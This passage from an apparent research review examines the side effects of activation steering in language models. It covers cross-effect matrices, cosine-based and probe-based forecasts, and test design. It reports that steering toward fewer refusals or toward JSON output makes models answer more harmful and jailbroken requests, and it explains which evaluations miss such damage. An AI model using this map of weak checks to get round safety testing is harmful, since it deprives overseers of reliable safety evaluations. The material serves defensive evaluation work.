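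They tested each vector on 96 prompts, 16 from each of six sets: ambiguous requests, coding tasks, questions about a document, messages from upset users, creative writing tasks and borderline-harmful requests. For every prompt, they generated four replies at each of five strengths, within a range that kept the text intact. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, then scored each reply on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

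For each prompt and behaviour, the researchers fitted a line to the scores at the five strengths. They averaged the slopes over the prompts and multiplied the average by the width of the strength range. If steering toward brevity lowers the score for empathy from 2.8 to 2.5 between the lowest and highest strengths, the effect is −0.3. These numbers form the cross-effect matrix, which has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

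To separate real effects from noise, they compared each average slope with its variation across prompts:

t = average slope / (standard deviation of the slopes / √96)

Each Gemma model had 3,432 pairs to test. Even if steering had no side effects, a 5 per cent threshold would produce about 170 false positives. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false positives among the accepted results below 5 per cent.

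After the correction, 33 per cent of the pairs showed a side effect in Gemma-3-4B, 49 per cent in Gemma-3-12B and 50 per cent in Qwen. The typical vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median significant effect was only 0.20 to 0.25 points, but the largest tenth of these effects exceeded 0.44 points in Gemma-3-4B and about 0.77 in the other two models. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points.

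The design could detect effects down to about 0.1, so some of the remaining pairs may have links too small to detect. Random directions changed the scores by about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the normal strength, but this check covered only six combinations and one random seed. The scores are a weaker point. A second model largely agreed with the first, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But when one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the model's scores, agreement reached the target of 0.70 on only four.

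One pattern accounts for about 64 per cent of the variance in the matrix. Vectors that make a model elaborate more tend to increase initiative, the use of examples and step-by-step teaching together, and to reduce brevity and punchiness, while vectors that make it terse do the reverse. In unsteered replies, the strongest pattern explains at most 10 per cent of the variance, so overlapping definitions of the behaviours don't fully explain the 64 per cent. Reply length explains at most 19 per cent of the measured effects.

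A test for elaboration would therefore reveal much of what a typical vector does in these models. But about half of the individual side effects, including most of those on safety behaviours in the Gemma models, come mostly from something other than elaboration.

Cosine similarity was a poor predictor of the effects in the matrix. Ong and colleagues fitted a line from cosine to effect and tested it on behaviours they had left out of the fit. The R² was 0.06 in Gemma-3-4B, 0.01 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.19 in Qwen. The best of several adjusted versions reached an R² of 0.23. However, the best version differed between models, so a developer would need the finished matrix to know which one to use.

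The correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal was −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 in the three models. The cosine would be a useful safety check only if this correlation were clearly positive. None of the values differs reliably from zero, and no confidence interval extended above 0.19, which rules out even a moderate positive correlation in this data.

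### What could reconcile the two results

Both teams tested Qwen2.5-7B. On that model, Li and colleagues found an R² of at least 0.85 in all three conditions, while Ong and colleagues found a correlation of −0.11, so a difference between models can't fully explain why their results disagree.

The differences in prompts and outcome measures probably matter more. Li and colleagues counted unsafe responses to clearly harmful requests. Ong and colleagues scored how strongly a reply declined, redirected or hedged, and averaged that score over all six prompt sets. Eighty of the 96 prompts came from sets such as coding and creative writing, where a model has little reason to refuse. The other 16 were borderline requests, including harmless ones that only sound dangerous. A vector could make a model much more willing to answer harmful requests and still barely change this average.

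The two studies also used different vectors. Li and colleagues' cosines fell into two groups on either side of zero, which makes a trend easy to see. Ong and colleagues steered toward many everyday qualities, such as humour and the use of analogies. If most of these had little to do with refusal, noise could have hidden a relation that holds for more extreme vectors.

The two teams may not even have used the same refusal direction. Li and colleagues compared harmful with harmless requests at each layer and kept the direction that best controlled refusal on separate prompts. Ong and colleagues seem to have used their own vector for strict refusal, which they built the same way as their other vectors. In Qwen, one team steered at layer 19 and the other at layer 13.

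Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. An obvious experiment would be to run the vectors from both works through both sets of tests in Qwen2.5-7B. For now, there is good evidence that cosine predicts how certain trait vectors change responses to harmful requests, but little evidence that it predicts side effects in general.

### Why similarity between vectors is not enough

Cosine similarity cannot predict some side effects, whatever the prompts. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward uncertainty disclosure made it less thorough. The cosine between the two vectors, like any symmetric measure of similarity, is the same in either order, so a prediction based on it must get one of these effects wrong.

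Ong and colleagues found 187 such pairs across the three models. They make up 18 to 26 per cent of the pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other. A stricter test confirmed the opposite signs in 174 of the 182 pairs with enough data.

This is consistent with the overlap formula f·v, where v is the vector the developer adds and f is the direction a later layer reads. A cosine check replaces f with the vector a developer would add to produce the other behaviour, which may differ from f. For example, the vector that makes a model express doubt may not be the direction later layers use to detect doubt.

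For the same reason, a developer can't separate two behaviours simply by making their steering vectors perpendicular. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tried this with the Big Five personality traits in Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*. They adjusted all five vectors together until the cosines between them were nearly zero, while keeping each one close to its original direction. They then steered each trait up and down, gave the model an interview based on a personality questionnaire, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the absolute difference in ratings between steering up and steering down in Llama.

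| Steered trait | Change in that trait, original → perpendicular | Largest change in another trait, original → perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 → 2.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 → 2.9 | 2.9 → 2.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 → 3.0 | 3.1 → 2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 → 3.7 | 2.8 → 3.1 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 → 3.2 | 3.1 → 3.1 |

Making the vectors perpendicular reduced the largest side effect for three traits, but it was still nearly as big as the intended effect or bigger. Steering toward openness with the perpendicular vectors changed extraversion by 3.0 points and openness itself by 2.9. Interference was similar in Ministral, although one side effect fell from 3.3 to 2.3.

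Under most of the adjustments that Bhandari and colleagues tried, Llama's text was also less fluent than in their earlier work. Its fluency score fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when they steered openness up, and from 3.8 to 2.8 when they steered it down. Some of the interference between traits may also come from the language model used as a judge, which may rate an outgoing answer as more open whatever made it outgoing.

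Perpendicular vectors may still help a developer control several traits at once. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) propose a sequential version in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, because simply adding vectors together can make them interfere destructively. Preventing this interference is a different goal from leaving every other trait unchanged.

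Perhaps a single direction is too simple a description of a behaviour. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, used two perpendicular directions for each behaviour, which together span a plane. They worked mainly with five categories of request that models often refuse, including requests for copyrighted material and for help with deception. They removed one category's plane from the activations and measured the change in

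m = log P("REFUSE") − log P("COMPLY")

on every category.

In Gemma-2-9B, removing a category's plane changed m on average by 5.0 on that category and by 4.7 on the others. A change of 4.7 multiplies or divides the odds of refusing by about 110. The effects were similarly unselective in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, while removing random planes had effects 147 to 319 times smaller. But all five categories concern the same decision to refuse or comply, so a plane from any of them probably contains part of that decision. Effects between unrelated behaviours could be much smaller.

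Sharma and colleagues removed the shared component before measuring the overlap between planes. The remaining overlap weakly predicted the size of the side effects, with correlations of 0.43 in Llama-3-8B, 0.21 in Mistral-7B and 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma and Llama, overlap predicted side effects better when the removed plane also lay close to the directions that separate refusing from complying. This could explain some of the asymmetry, because one category's plane can lie closer to those directions than another's. The pattern was weaker in Mistral, and the researchers also describe the opposite pattern in several of the larger models, where planes further from those directions had stronger effects.

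Removing more directions per category made the intervention less precise at one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Removing one direction changed the intended category 1.75 times as much as the others, but the ratio fell to 1.13 with two directions and 0.82 with three. Describing a behaviour with more directions may explain its side effects better, but removing all of those directions does more damage.

### Forecasting how a vector will spread

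Ong and colleagues designed a forecast that treats the steered and the measured behaviour differently. It requires a steering vector v for the behaviour the developer wants to change, and ordinary replies from the unsteered model. They used 1,288 to 2,039 replies per model.

The developer records the activations for these replies at the layer where steering would be applied and at one four or five layers later. The developer then fits a linear regression, which gives a matrix W that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. Multiplying W by the steering vector v estimates how steering would change the activations at the later layer.

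The developer also needs a probe for every behaviour that might change. The scoring model rates the unsteered replies, and a second regression learns weights r that predict the rating from the later activations. The forecast is the dot product of the two results:

forecast = ⟨Wv, r⟩

A positive value means that steering should strengthen the behaviour, and a negative value means that it should weaken it.

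Take a model with two-dimensional activations, where the vector for thoroughness is (1, 0) and the vector for uncertainty disclosure is (0, 1). Their cosine is zero. Suppose that the probes at the later layer are also (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that

W = [[1, −0.3], [0.5, 1]]

Multiplying W by the thoroughness vector gives (1, 0.5), so the forecast for uncertainty disclosure is +0.5. Multiplying it by the disclosure vector gives (−0.3, 1), so the forecast for thoroughness is −0.3. The forecasts have opposite signs, as the measured effects did in Gemma-3-4B. Perpendicular vectors can interfere, as these two do, because the layers between the edit and the probe mix the two components.

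To test the forecast, the researchers held out each steered behaviour in turn and predicted its whole row of the matrix. They ranked the behaviours from the one steering raised most to the one it lowered most, and compared the predicted ranking with the measured one. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
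| Cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Cosine, adjusted for what the directions share | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without W, ⟨v, r⟩ | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Full forecast, ⟨Wv, r⟩ | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the row of the most similar measured vector | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Ceiling set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The full forecast beats every other method that a developer could use without steering, but remains far below the ceiling. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. Across all 67 behaviours, the correlations fall to between 0.22 and 0.30, and simpler methods do slightly better than the full forecast in both Gemma models. Copying the row of a similar vector works best, but someone must already have measured that row.

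Most of the error comes from the probes. When Ong and colleagues steered the models and applied the same probes to the resulting activations, the correlations were 0.33, 0.45 and 0.34, little better overall than the forecast's. The probes were trained on ordinary replies, and steering can push activations outside the range seen in those replies.

The forecast predicts signs better than rankings. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, it got the sign right in 68 per cent of cases in Gemma-3-4B, 78 per cent in Gemma-3-12B and 71 per cent in Qwen. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50 to 58 per cent of the time. Cosine, applied to its own top tenth, scored 66, 75 and 67 per cent, which is within statistical noise of the forecast. In these cases, the forecast's clearest advantage is that it can be used for more behaviours, because it needs only a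 probe for the measured behaviour, while cosine needs a working steering vector, which some behaviours don't have.

It is less useful for predicting the size of an effect, which depends mostly on the behaviour being measured. The measured behaviour alone explains 34 to 49 per cent of the variance in effect size, compared with 5 to 15 per cent for the steered behaviour alone. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of 53 traits in two open models, also finds that some traits are far easier to steer than others. In one of the models, steering toward "hyperbolic" raised that trait's score by 42 points on average, while steering toward "respectful" slightly lowered its score. The outcome of steering two traits together also depended on whether each was easy to steer or already part of the model's default behaviour.

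A simple average beats the forecast at finding the largest effects. For each measured behaviour, Ong and colleagues averaged the effects of all the other vectors, then used these averages to rank the behaviours a new vector would change most. Of the top five behaviours in this ranking, 42 to 54 per cent were among the largest tenth of effects, compared with 25 to 34 per cent for the forecast. But the average can only be calculated if the effects of other vectors have already been measured on the same model.

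### Using a forecast to plan tests

A developer who has a cross-effect matrix can first check the behaviours that most vectors change. In Gemma-3-4B, changes in initiative and the use of examples are repeatedly among the strongest effects. The developer can then use the forecast to add behaviours that this particular vector is likely to affect, and to see whether each is likely to rise or fall. Without a matrix, the forecast is the better starting point.

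The length of Wv may help a developer choose between candidate vectors. Its rank correlation with their total side effects was 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 in the three models. These correlations arose partly because the researchers ran the vectors at different strengths. After they adjusted for strength, the correlations fell to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the result for Gemma-3-4B was no longer statistically clear.

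A strongly negative cosine between a vector and the refusal direction is a good reason to test refusals early. Calculating the cosine takes almost no computation, and in experiments by Li and colleagues, vectors with strongly negative cosines usually made the models less safe.

None of these predictions can show that a direction is safe to use. The tenth of pairs that the forecast ranked highest contained only 18 to 23 per cent of the largest measured effects, so a developer who tested only those pairs would miss about four in five. Testing the top half would still miss 31 to 38 per cent. The forecast is even less certain for the four core safety behaviours, where its average rank correlation was 0.18 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.23 in Qwen, and each ranking had only four items. Ong and colleagues also didn't test jailbreaks, so a forecast of small side effects is not evidence of robust selectivity.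 A cosine of zero doesn't show that a direction is safe either, since vectors with exactly that cosine still changed Qwen2.5-14B's unsafe responses by 17 points on average under template A.

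## Which tests reveal the damage and which miss it

No forecast can show that a direction is safe to use, so a developer has to steer the model and measure what changes. Whether the direction then looks safe depends on which tests the developer runs. Goyal and Daumé reviewed how twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks checked for side effects. Eight tested general selectivity, two tested control selectivity, and none tested robust selectivity. Goyal and Daumé ran all three kinds of test on the same steered models.

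### Needless refusals under three kinds of test

The steering was meant to reduce needless refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B. Two of the five methods steer with a difference in means or the weights of a probe. Two others, ReFT-r1 and a simpler supervised vector, learn the vector from examples of the desired replies. To protect justified refusals, the fifth method, partial orthogonalisation, computes one direction for needless refusals and another for justified ones, then removes some of their overlap before steering with the first.

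The researchers also gave the other four methods some protection by adding harmful requests paired with refusals to the examples of desired behaviour. For methods with an adjustable strength, they chose the value that best separated harmless requests from harmful ones, so that the model answered many of the former and few of the latter.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The top row shows scores out of 100, and the other rows show changes in points. The safety scores come from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content.

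| Method | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | GSM8K | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84 | 55 | 45 | 97 | 55 |
| Difference in means | +8 | −7 | +5 | −4 | −28 |
| Probe weights | +10 | 0 | +2 | −10 | −30 |
| Supervised vector | +4 | −8 | +3 | +1 | −19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +5 | +3 | +6 | −3 | −23 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | +9 | −1 | +2 | −3 | −25 |

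MMLU and GSM8K measure general selectivity, and none of their changes in this model was statistically significant. Plain harmful requests measure control selectivity, and only one method caused a significant drop, of 10 points. A developer who ran only these tests would probably have approved the other four methods. Under jailbreak prompts, which measure robust selectivity, all five methods did serious damage, lowering the safety score from 55 to between 25 and 36.

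Partial orthogonalisation lost 25 points despite its built-in protection. It raised the share of a harder set of harmless requests that the model answered from 43 to 100 per cent, so it looked close to ideal on both the target behaviour and plain harmful requests. Accepting a smaller improvement didn't avoid the damage either. ReFT-r1 achieved half the gain of the probe weights but lost about three quarters as much safety.

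Safety under jailbreak prompts also fell with every method in the other models, by 5 to 18 points in Qwen, 8 to 15 in Llama-3.2-3B and 10 to 16 in Gemma. Plain requests revealed some of this drop. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, steering with probe weights lowered safety by 8 points on both plain requests and jailbreak prompts.

### Why plain requests can miss the damage

Goyal and Daumé looked for an explanation in the activations. In a two-dimensional plot of one layer of Qwen, harmful requests with jailbreak prompts lay close to harmless requests, while plain harmful requests lay further away. The plot leaves out thousands of dimensions, so it supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

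A test can miss the damage if its prompts are far from the threshold at which the model's behavior changes. Suppose a model refuses whenever its reading along some direction is above zero. Plain harmful requests have a reading of 5 and disguised ones a reading of 1. Steering lowers every reading by 2, to 3 for the plain requests and −1 for the disguised ones. The model still refuses the plain requests but now answers the disguised ones, so a test with only plain requests would show no change in refusals.

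The methods may also have passed the plain test partly because the researchers had compared strengths on plain harmful requests and rejected the settings that did badly. A developer therefore needs to check a setting with a different kind of test from the one used to choose it.

Adding refused harmful requests to the contrast set had little effect. Difference-in-means steering lost 28 points in Llama-3.1-8B with or without them. Including jailbreak prompts when tuning the vector or its strength might work better, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the result may not carry over to new attacks.

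### The same pattern with misleading context

Robust selectivity also matters when nobody is attacking the model. Language models often answer questions using a supplied document, but their answers sometimes don't follow the document when it contradicts what they learned in training. Goyal and Daumé used the same five methods to make the models rely more on the document.

For example, the Arkansas Razorbacks won the American college basketball championship in 1994. If the supplied text names Duke as that year's winner, the steered model should answer "Duke". It should still answer "Arkansas" from memory when there is no text or when the text contains only an irrelevant fact, such as Kentucky's win in 1996.

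The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each situation, first for the original model and then as a range over the five methods.

| Model | Text contradicts memory | No text | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 → 52–57 | 49 → 43–52 | 46 → 21–25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52 → 60–67 | 32 → 25–32 | 22 → 4–8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55 → 76–82 | 42 → 39–47 | 25 → 1–8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55 → 63–69 | 18 → 14–20 | 14 → 1–4 |

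Steering improved the target behaviour in every model and mostly preserved answers from memory. When the prompt included irrelevant text, however, accuracy fell by about half in Llama-3.1-8B and, with some methods, almost to zero in Qwen and Gemma. This could happen in ordinary use if a search tool retrieves a passage about the wrong year.

The contrast set may explain the result. It contained questions with no text and text that contradicted the model's memory, but no irrelevant passages. It didn't distinguish relying on relevant text from relying on any text, so the vectors probably made the model rely more on text whether or not it was relevant.

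### Side effects across nine safety perspectives

Goyal and Daumé chose related behaviours that they expected steering to affect. Siu and colleagues searched more widely with *SteeringSafety*, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The benchmark has 18 datasets covering nine perspectives:

- refusal of harmful requests
- intrinsic hallucination, where an answer conflicts with the supplied text
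- extrinsic hallucination, where the model invents facts
- implicit bias, or stereotyping in multiple-choice questions
- explicit bias, or agreement with toxic statements about groups
- social behaviour, including sycophancy and claims to be human
- reasoning
- epistemic integrity, including common misconceptions and faithful rewording of a user's opinion
- normative judgement, meaning everyday morality and political views

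The paper tests five methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Three use a difference in mean activations as the direction. One of these ablates the direction, another sets the component along it to its average on examples without the concept, and the third, from Panickssery and colleagues, adds it after the prompt. The other two methods, PCA and LAT, add the direction along which the activations vary most.

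For each combination of model, method and target, they calculated

entanglement = √( (1/n) Σ (steered score − original score)² )

where the sum runs over the n datasets outside the target perspective. Suppose there are 16 such datasets. If one score falls by 20 points and the rest stay the same, the entanglement is √(400/16), or 5. It is also 5 if all 16 scores change by 5 points. The score therefore can't distinguish one severe side effect from many moderate ones.

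The table shows the side effects of steering to reduce hallucination and bias, in percentage points. The harmful share is the part of the squared change that comes from scores getting worse. Political views are left out because neither direction of change counts as worse.

| Measured perspective | Hallucination steering | Harmful share | Bias steering | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normative judgement | 6.9 | 90% | 3.4 | 93% |
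| Social behaviour | 4.2 | 62% | 3.7 | 67% |
| Epistemic integrity | 3.1 | 61% | 3.1 | 76% |
| Bias | 2.9 | 83% | (target) | |
| Hallucination | (target) | | 2.2 | 52% |
| Reasoning | 1.1 | 91% | 0.8 | 85% |
| Refusal | 0.8 | 70% | 0.7 | 87% |

Side effects on reasoning stayed below 2 per cent whatever the steering target, while normative judgement and social behaviour changed most. Developers often check steered models with reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, so they may be testing where side effects are smallest.

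Siu and colleagues found only small changes in refusal, but they measured it with obviously harmful requests and no jailbreak prompts. Most of Goyal and Daumé's methods passed a similar plain test. The small changes therefore don't show whether the models would still refuse a disguised request.

Some side effects were hard to predict, even in direction. Steering against intrinsic hallucination made Gemma agree with more left-leaning opinions and Llama with more right-leaning ones. Across models and methods, hallucination steering shifted political views by as much as 28 per cent to the left and 25 per cent to the right.

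Such results depend heavily on the scoring method. In the main experiments on Llama, two thirds of the replies to the political questions were not valid answers. Counting only valid choices could have made a change in formatting look like a change in opinion, so Siu and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers.

Two vectors for the same target can also have different side effects. In Llama, both PCA and Panickssery and colleagues' method improved accuracy by about half on questions that test extrinsic hallucination. PCA also reduced intrinsic hallucination, while the other method increased it. The two methods would have looked about equally good if only extrinsic hallucination had been tested.

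The results for social behaviour are the least certain, because they depend on GPT-4o as a judge. Its agreement with human raters averaged 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Siu and colleagues advise reading these results as trends. They also limited replies to 64 tokens, so their tests would miss damage that appears later in a long answer.

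### How much of the change is harmful

Siu and colleagues classified 990 changes on datasets outside the target, including those from experiments that suppressed refusals. Of these, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. Harmful changes made up 52 per cent of the total but 84.3 per cent of the squared entanglement.

Both figures can be right because squaring gives large changes more weight. If one score falls by 10 points and another rises by 4, half of the changes are harmful, but the fall contributes 100 of the 116 squared points, or 86 per cent. In these experiments, a little over half of the side effects were harmful, but the large ones were mostly harmful.

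Steering that improves one safety measure can worsen others. In another experiment, steering toward better moral judgement raised Llama's score on everyday moral dilemmas by up to 21.2 per cent. Two of the steering methods also reduced intrinsic hallucination, but they increased extrinsic hallucination and both kinds of bias.

A developer might want a single number that weighs the benefit of steering against its side effects. Siu and colleagues divide effectiveness by entanglement, with effectiveness defined as the average of

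(steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

over the target's datasets. This is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved. The ratio was above 1 in 13 of 15 combinations of model and method for bias steering, but in only 2 of 15 for hallucination steering. In Gemma, four of the five methods for reducing hallucination had negative ratios, which means that the target behaviour got worse.

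The gap between bias and hallucination steering comes partly from the formula. The models already did well on the bias tests, so small gains produced high effectiveness scores. Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.92 gives an effectiveness of 20 per cent, while a 2-point change on another dataset counts as 2 points of entanglement. Siu and colleagues left entanglement unscaled so that readers could see the size of each change. The ratio is therefore useful for comparing methods on the same target and model, but a ratio above 1 doesn't mean that the benefits outweigh the damage.

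### What the KL filter and conditional steering change

For each vector, Siu and colleagues tried several layers, and several strengths if the method used a strength setting. Of the settings that passed a KL filter with the usual cut-off of 0.1, they chose the one that did best on the target and used it for the main results. They then repeated the experiments without the filter, and again with conditional steering instead of the filter.

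Removing the filter made hallucination steering more effective but often more than doubled entanglement. The filter is therefore worth using, but it doesn't guarantee selectivity, since hallucination steering still changed normative judgement by 6.9 points with it. The researchers chose the settings for their effect on the target, so a search that also penalised side effects might have found better ones.

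Conditional steering used a gate from earlier work by Lee and colleagues, which allows steering only if the cosine similarity between the prompt's activations and a reference vector is on the required side of a threshold. Conditional steering was usually the most effective way to reduce hallucination, and it added only a little entanglement compared with the filtered setting.

Conditional steering still caused serious damage in some cases. When used against intrinsic hallucination in Llama, it made the model answer more harmful requests, show much more explicit bias and do worse on moral judgement. A developer who looked only at the average result for conditional steering would have missed these effects.

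Conditional steering did poorly on bias. Siu and colleagues attribute this to the gate opening too often, because bias questions resemble the ordinary instructions used to calibrate it. This fits some of the implicit-bias results in Gemma, where three of the five gates had an F1 score of only 0.76. F1 combines the share of intended prompts that a gate catches with the share of its activations that are correct, and a perfect gate scores 1.

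The explanation fits Llama less well, since all of its gates for implicit bias scored at least 0.96. These gates may have responded to the format of the questions. The implicit-bias questions and many of the benchmark's other questions are multiple-choice, while the calibration instructions are not. A gate that responds to format could separate the two calibration sets almost perfectly and still open on unrelated multiple-choice questions. A developer can check for this by counting how often the gate opens on each of the other test sets.

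### When a harmless goal makes a model less safe

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of steering that a developer might use to make a model more helpful, one to reduce needless refusals and one to make the model reply in JSON, a structured text format that software can read. They computed both vectors from harmless requests only, and got the JSON vector by comparing the same requests with and without an instruction to use the format.

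The steering worked as intended in Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. The share of valid JSON replies rose by 6 to 13 percentage points, and refusals of harmless requests fell from 9 to 6 per cent in Llama-2, from 2 to 0 per cent in Llama-3 and from 18 to 1 per cent in Gemma.

The researchers then measured how often the models gave harmful answers to the 400 requests in HarmBench. They presented the requests both plainly and through an automated jailbreak attack.

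| Model | Steering | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| | JSON | 11.5% | 88.8% |
| | Fewer refusals | 16.0% | 94.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 2.0% | 71.0% |
| | JSON | 20.0% | 79.5% |
| | Fewer refusals | 38.5% | 81.2% |
| Gemma-7B | None | 3.2% | 71.0% |
| | JSON | 15.5% | 90.2% |
| | Fewer refusals | 25.5% | 93.5% |

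Steering Llama-3 removed its last needless refusals, which had affected only 2 per cent of harmless requests, but raised harmful answers to plain requests by 36.5 points. The JSON result is more surprising, because a developer has little reason to run safety tests after changing an output format.

Plain requests were enough to reveal the damage in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, unlike in most of Goyal and Daumé's. This is probably partly because Goyal and Daumé considered harmful requests when choosing their settings, while Xiong and colleagues did not. Differences in the models and vectors may also have contributed.

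For Llama-3, the plain test was more sensitive than the test under attack. Steering to reduce refusals raised the rate of harmful answers by 36.5 percentage points on plain requests but by only 10.2 under attack. The unsteered model already failed 71 per cent of the time under attack, so that rate could rise by at most 29 points. A test can miss damage if the original model nearly always fails it, or if its cases are so easy that a model with weakened defences still passes.

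Xiong and colleagues also measured how steering changed next-token probabilities. The KL divergence was highest in the first few tokens of a reply, where a model usually begins either a refusal or an answer, and then fell quickly. This early divergence was especially high on harmful requests. A KL filter that uses only ordinary instructions would probably underestimate the change, so a developer could add harmful requests to the filter's sample. The divergence still wouldn't show whether refusals had become weaker or stronger, since it rises in both cases.

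The activations were less useful as a warning, because a developer could not have used a two-dimensional map of one layer to tell which vector would do more damage. On that map, 60.8 per cent of harmful requests crossed to the harmless side after steering to reduce refusals, and 58.2 per cent did after JSON steering. Yet steering to reduce refusals produced more harmful answers to plain requests than JSON steering did in every model.

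Xiong and colleagues tested a possible remedy, adding harmful requests to the data for the vector that reduces refusals. In a preliminary test, models steered with the new vector were safer than those steered with the original. A similar change barely helped Goyal and Daumé's difference-in-means vector, so it is too early to rely on this remedy.

### When the target score hides the side effect

Even a test of the target behaviour can miss the damage. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* examines steering meant to reduce social bias in pretrained models, which have learned only to predict text, and in fine-tuned ones. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotypes. The aggregate score did not show this difference.

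Suppose a model's outputs are 40 per cent stereotypical, 40 per cent non-stereotypical and 20 per cent unrelated, and the bias score is the non-stereotypical share.

| | Stereotypical | Non-stereotypical | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Steering works as intended | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Steering suppresses unrelated outputs | 40% | 50% | 10% |

The score rises from 40 to 50 per cent in both cases, but only the intended steering reduces stereotypes. A developer can tell the two cases apart by reporting each type of output separately.

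*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* hypothesises that fine-tuning may concentrate a model's activations in fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap more. This matters in practice because models deployed as assistants are nearly always fine-tuned. A vector that looks selective in a pretrained model needs new tests after fine-tuning.

### Matching tests to damage

No single test covers all of these failures. The table lists what each kind can detect and what it is likely to miss.

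| Test | Damage it can detect | Damage it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KL filter on ordinary instructions | Broad disturbance, usually from steering too strongly | Changes that occur mainly on harmful or unusual requests |
| Fluency, knowledge and reasoning tests | Broken text and lost abilities | Changes in refusals, moral judgement or social behaviour |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | An increase in needless refusals | A loss of justified refusals |
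| Plain harmful requests | A large loss of justified refusals | Refusals that have weakened but still hold on easy cases |
| Jailbreak prompts | Weakened refusals that plain requests don't reveal | Weakness to other attacks, and further damage in a model that already fails |
| Irrelevant or misleading context | Too much reliance on supplied text | Side effects that don't involve supplied text |
| A broad set of behaviours | Side effects that nobody expected | Behaviours outside the set, and severe losses hidden in an average |
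| Target score split by type of output | Gains that come from suppressing the wrong outputs | Side effects outside the target test |

Testing many behaviours doesn't replace adversarial testing. Siu and colleagues' 18 datasets and Ong and colleagues' cross-effect matrix both cover a wide range, but neither tests whether refusals hold up against jailbreak prompts. Goyal and Daumé's tests check this, but they would miss a shift in political views or a rise in sycophancy.

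Testing a single vector broadly takes a moderate amount of compute. Siu and colleagues estimate that computing a direction, choosing its settings and running all of their tests takes one to three hours on one GPU for models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Jailbreak tests take additional time, but Goyal and Daumé needed only 25 jailbreak prompts and 100 harmful requests to find damage that their other tests had mostly missed.

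## Whether a direction that detects a concept can also edit it cleanly

In Goyal and Daumé's tests on Llama-3.1-8B, steering with a probe's weights did more damage to safety than any other method they tested. A probe is trained to tell two groups of activations apart, without any test of what happens when someone changes the activations along its weights. It can therefore detect a concept accurately even if steering with its weights doesn't change that concept cleanly.

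A probe's accuracy is evidence that a direction predicts a concept, though it can mislead even about that. It is not evidence that changing the activations along that direction will change the concept and nothing else.

### What a probe's accuracy can prove

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may score well because it has learned the task, not because the activations contain the answer. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a check. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. There were 45 possible labels. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed label chosen at random from the same 45, so "dog" might always be number 17. Because these labels are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising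 its label.

| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on the control task | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes predicted parts of speech equally well. But the large nonlinear probe memorised random labels nearly as well, so its accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and on random labels its selectivity, which is unrelated to the selectivity of an intervention.

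Comparing layers by this gap instead of by accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but the gap was larger on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points). The first layer's higher accuracy may be because individual words are easier to recognise from it.

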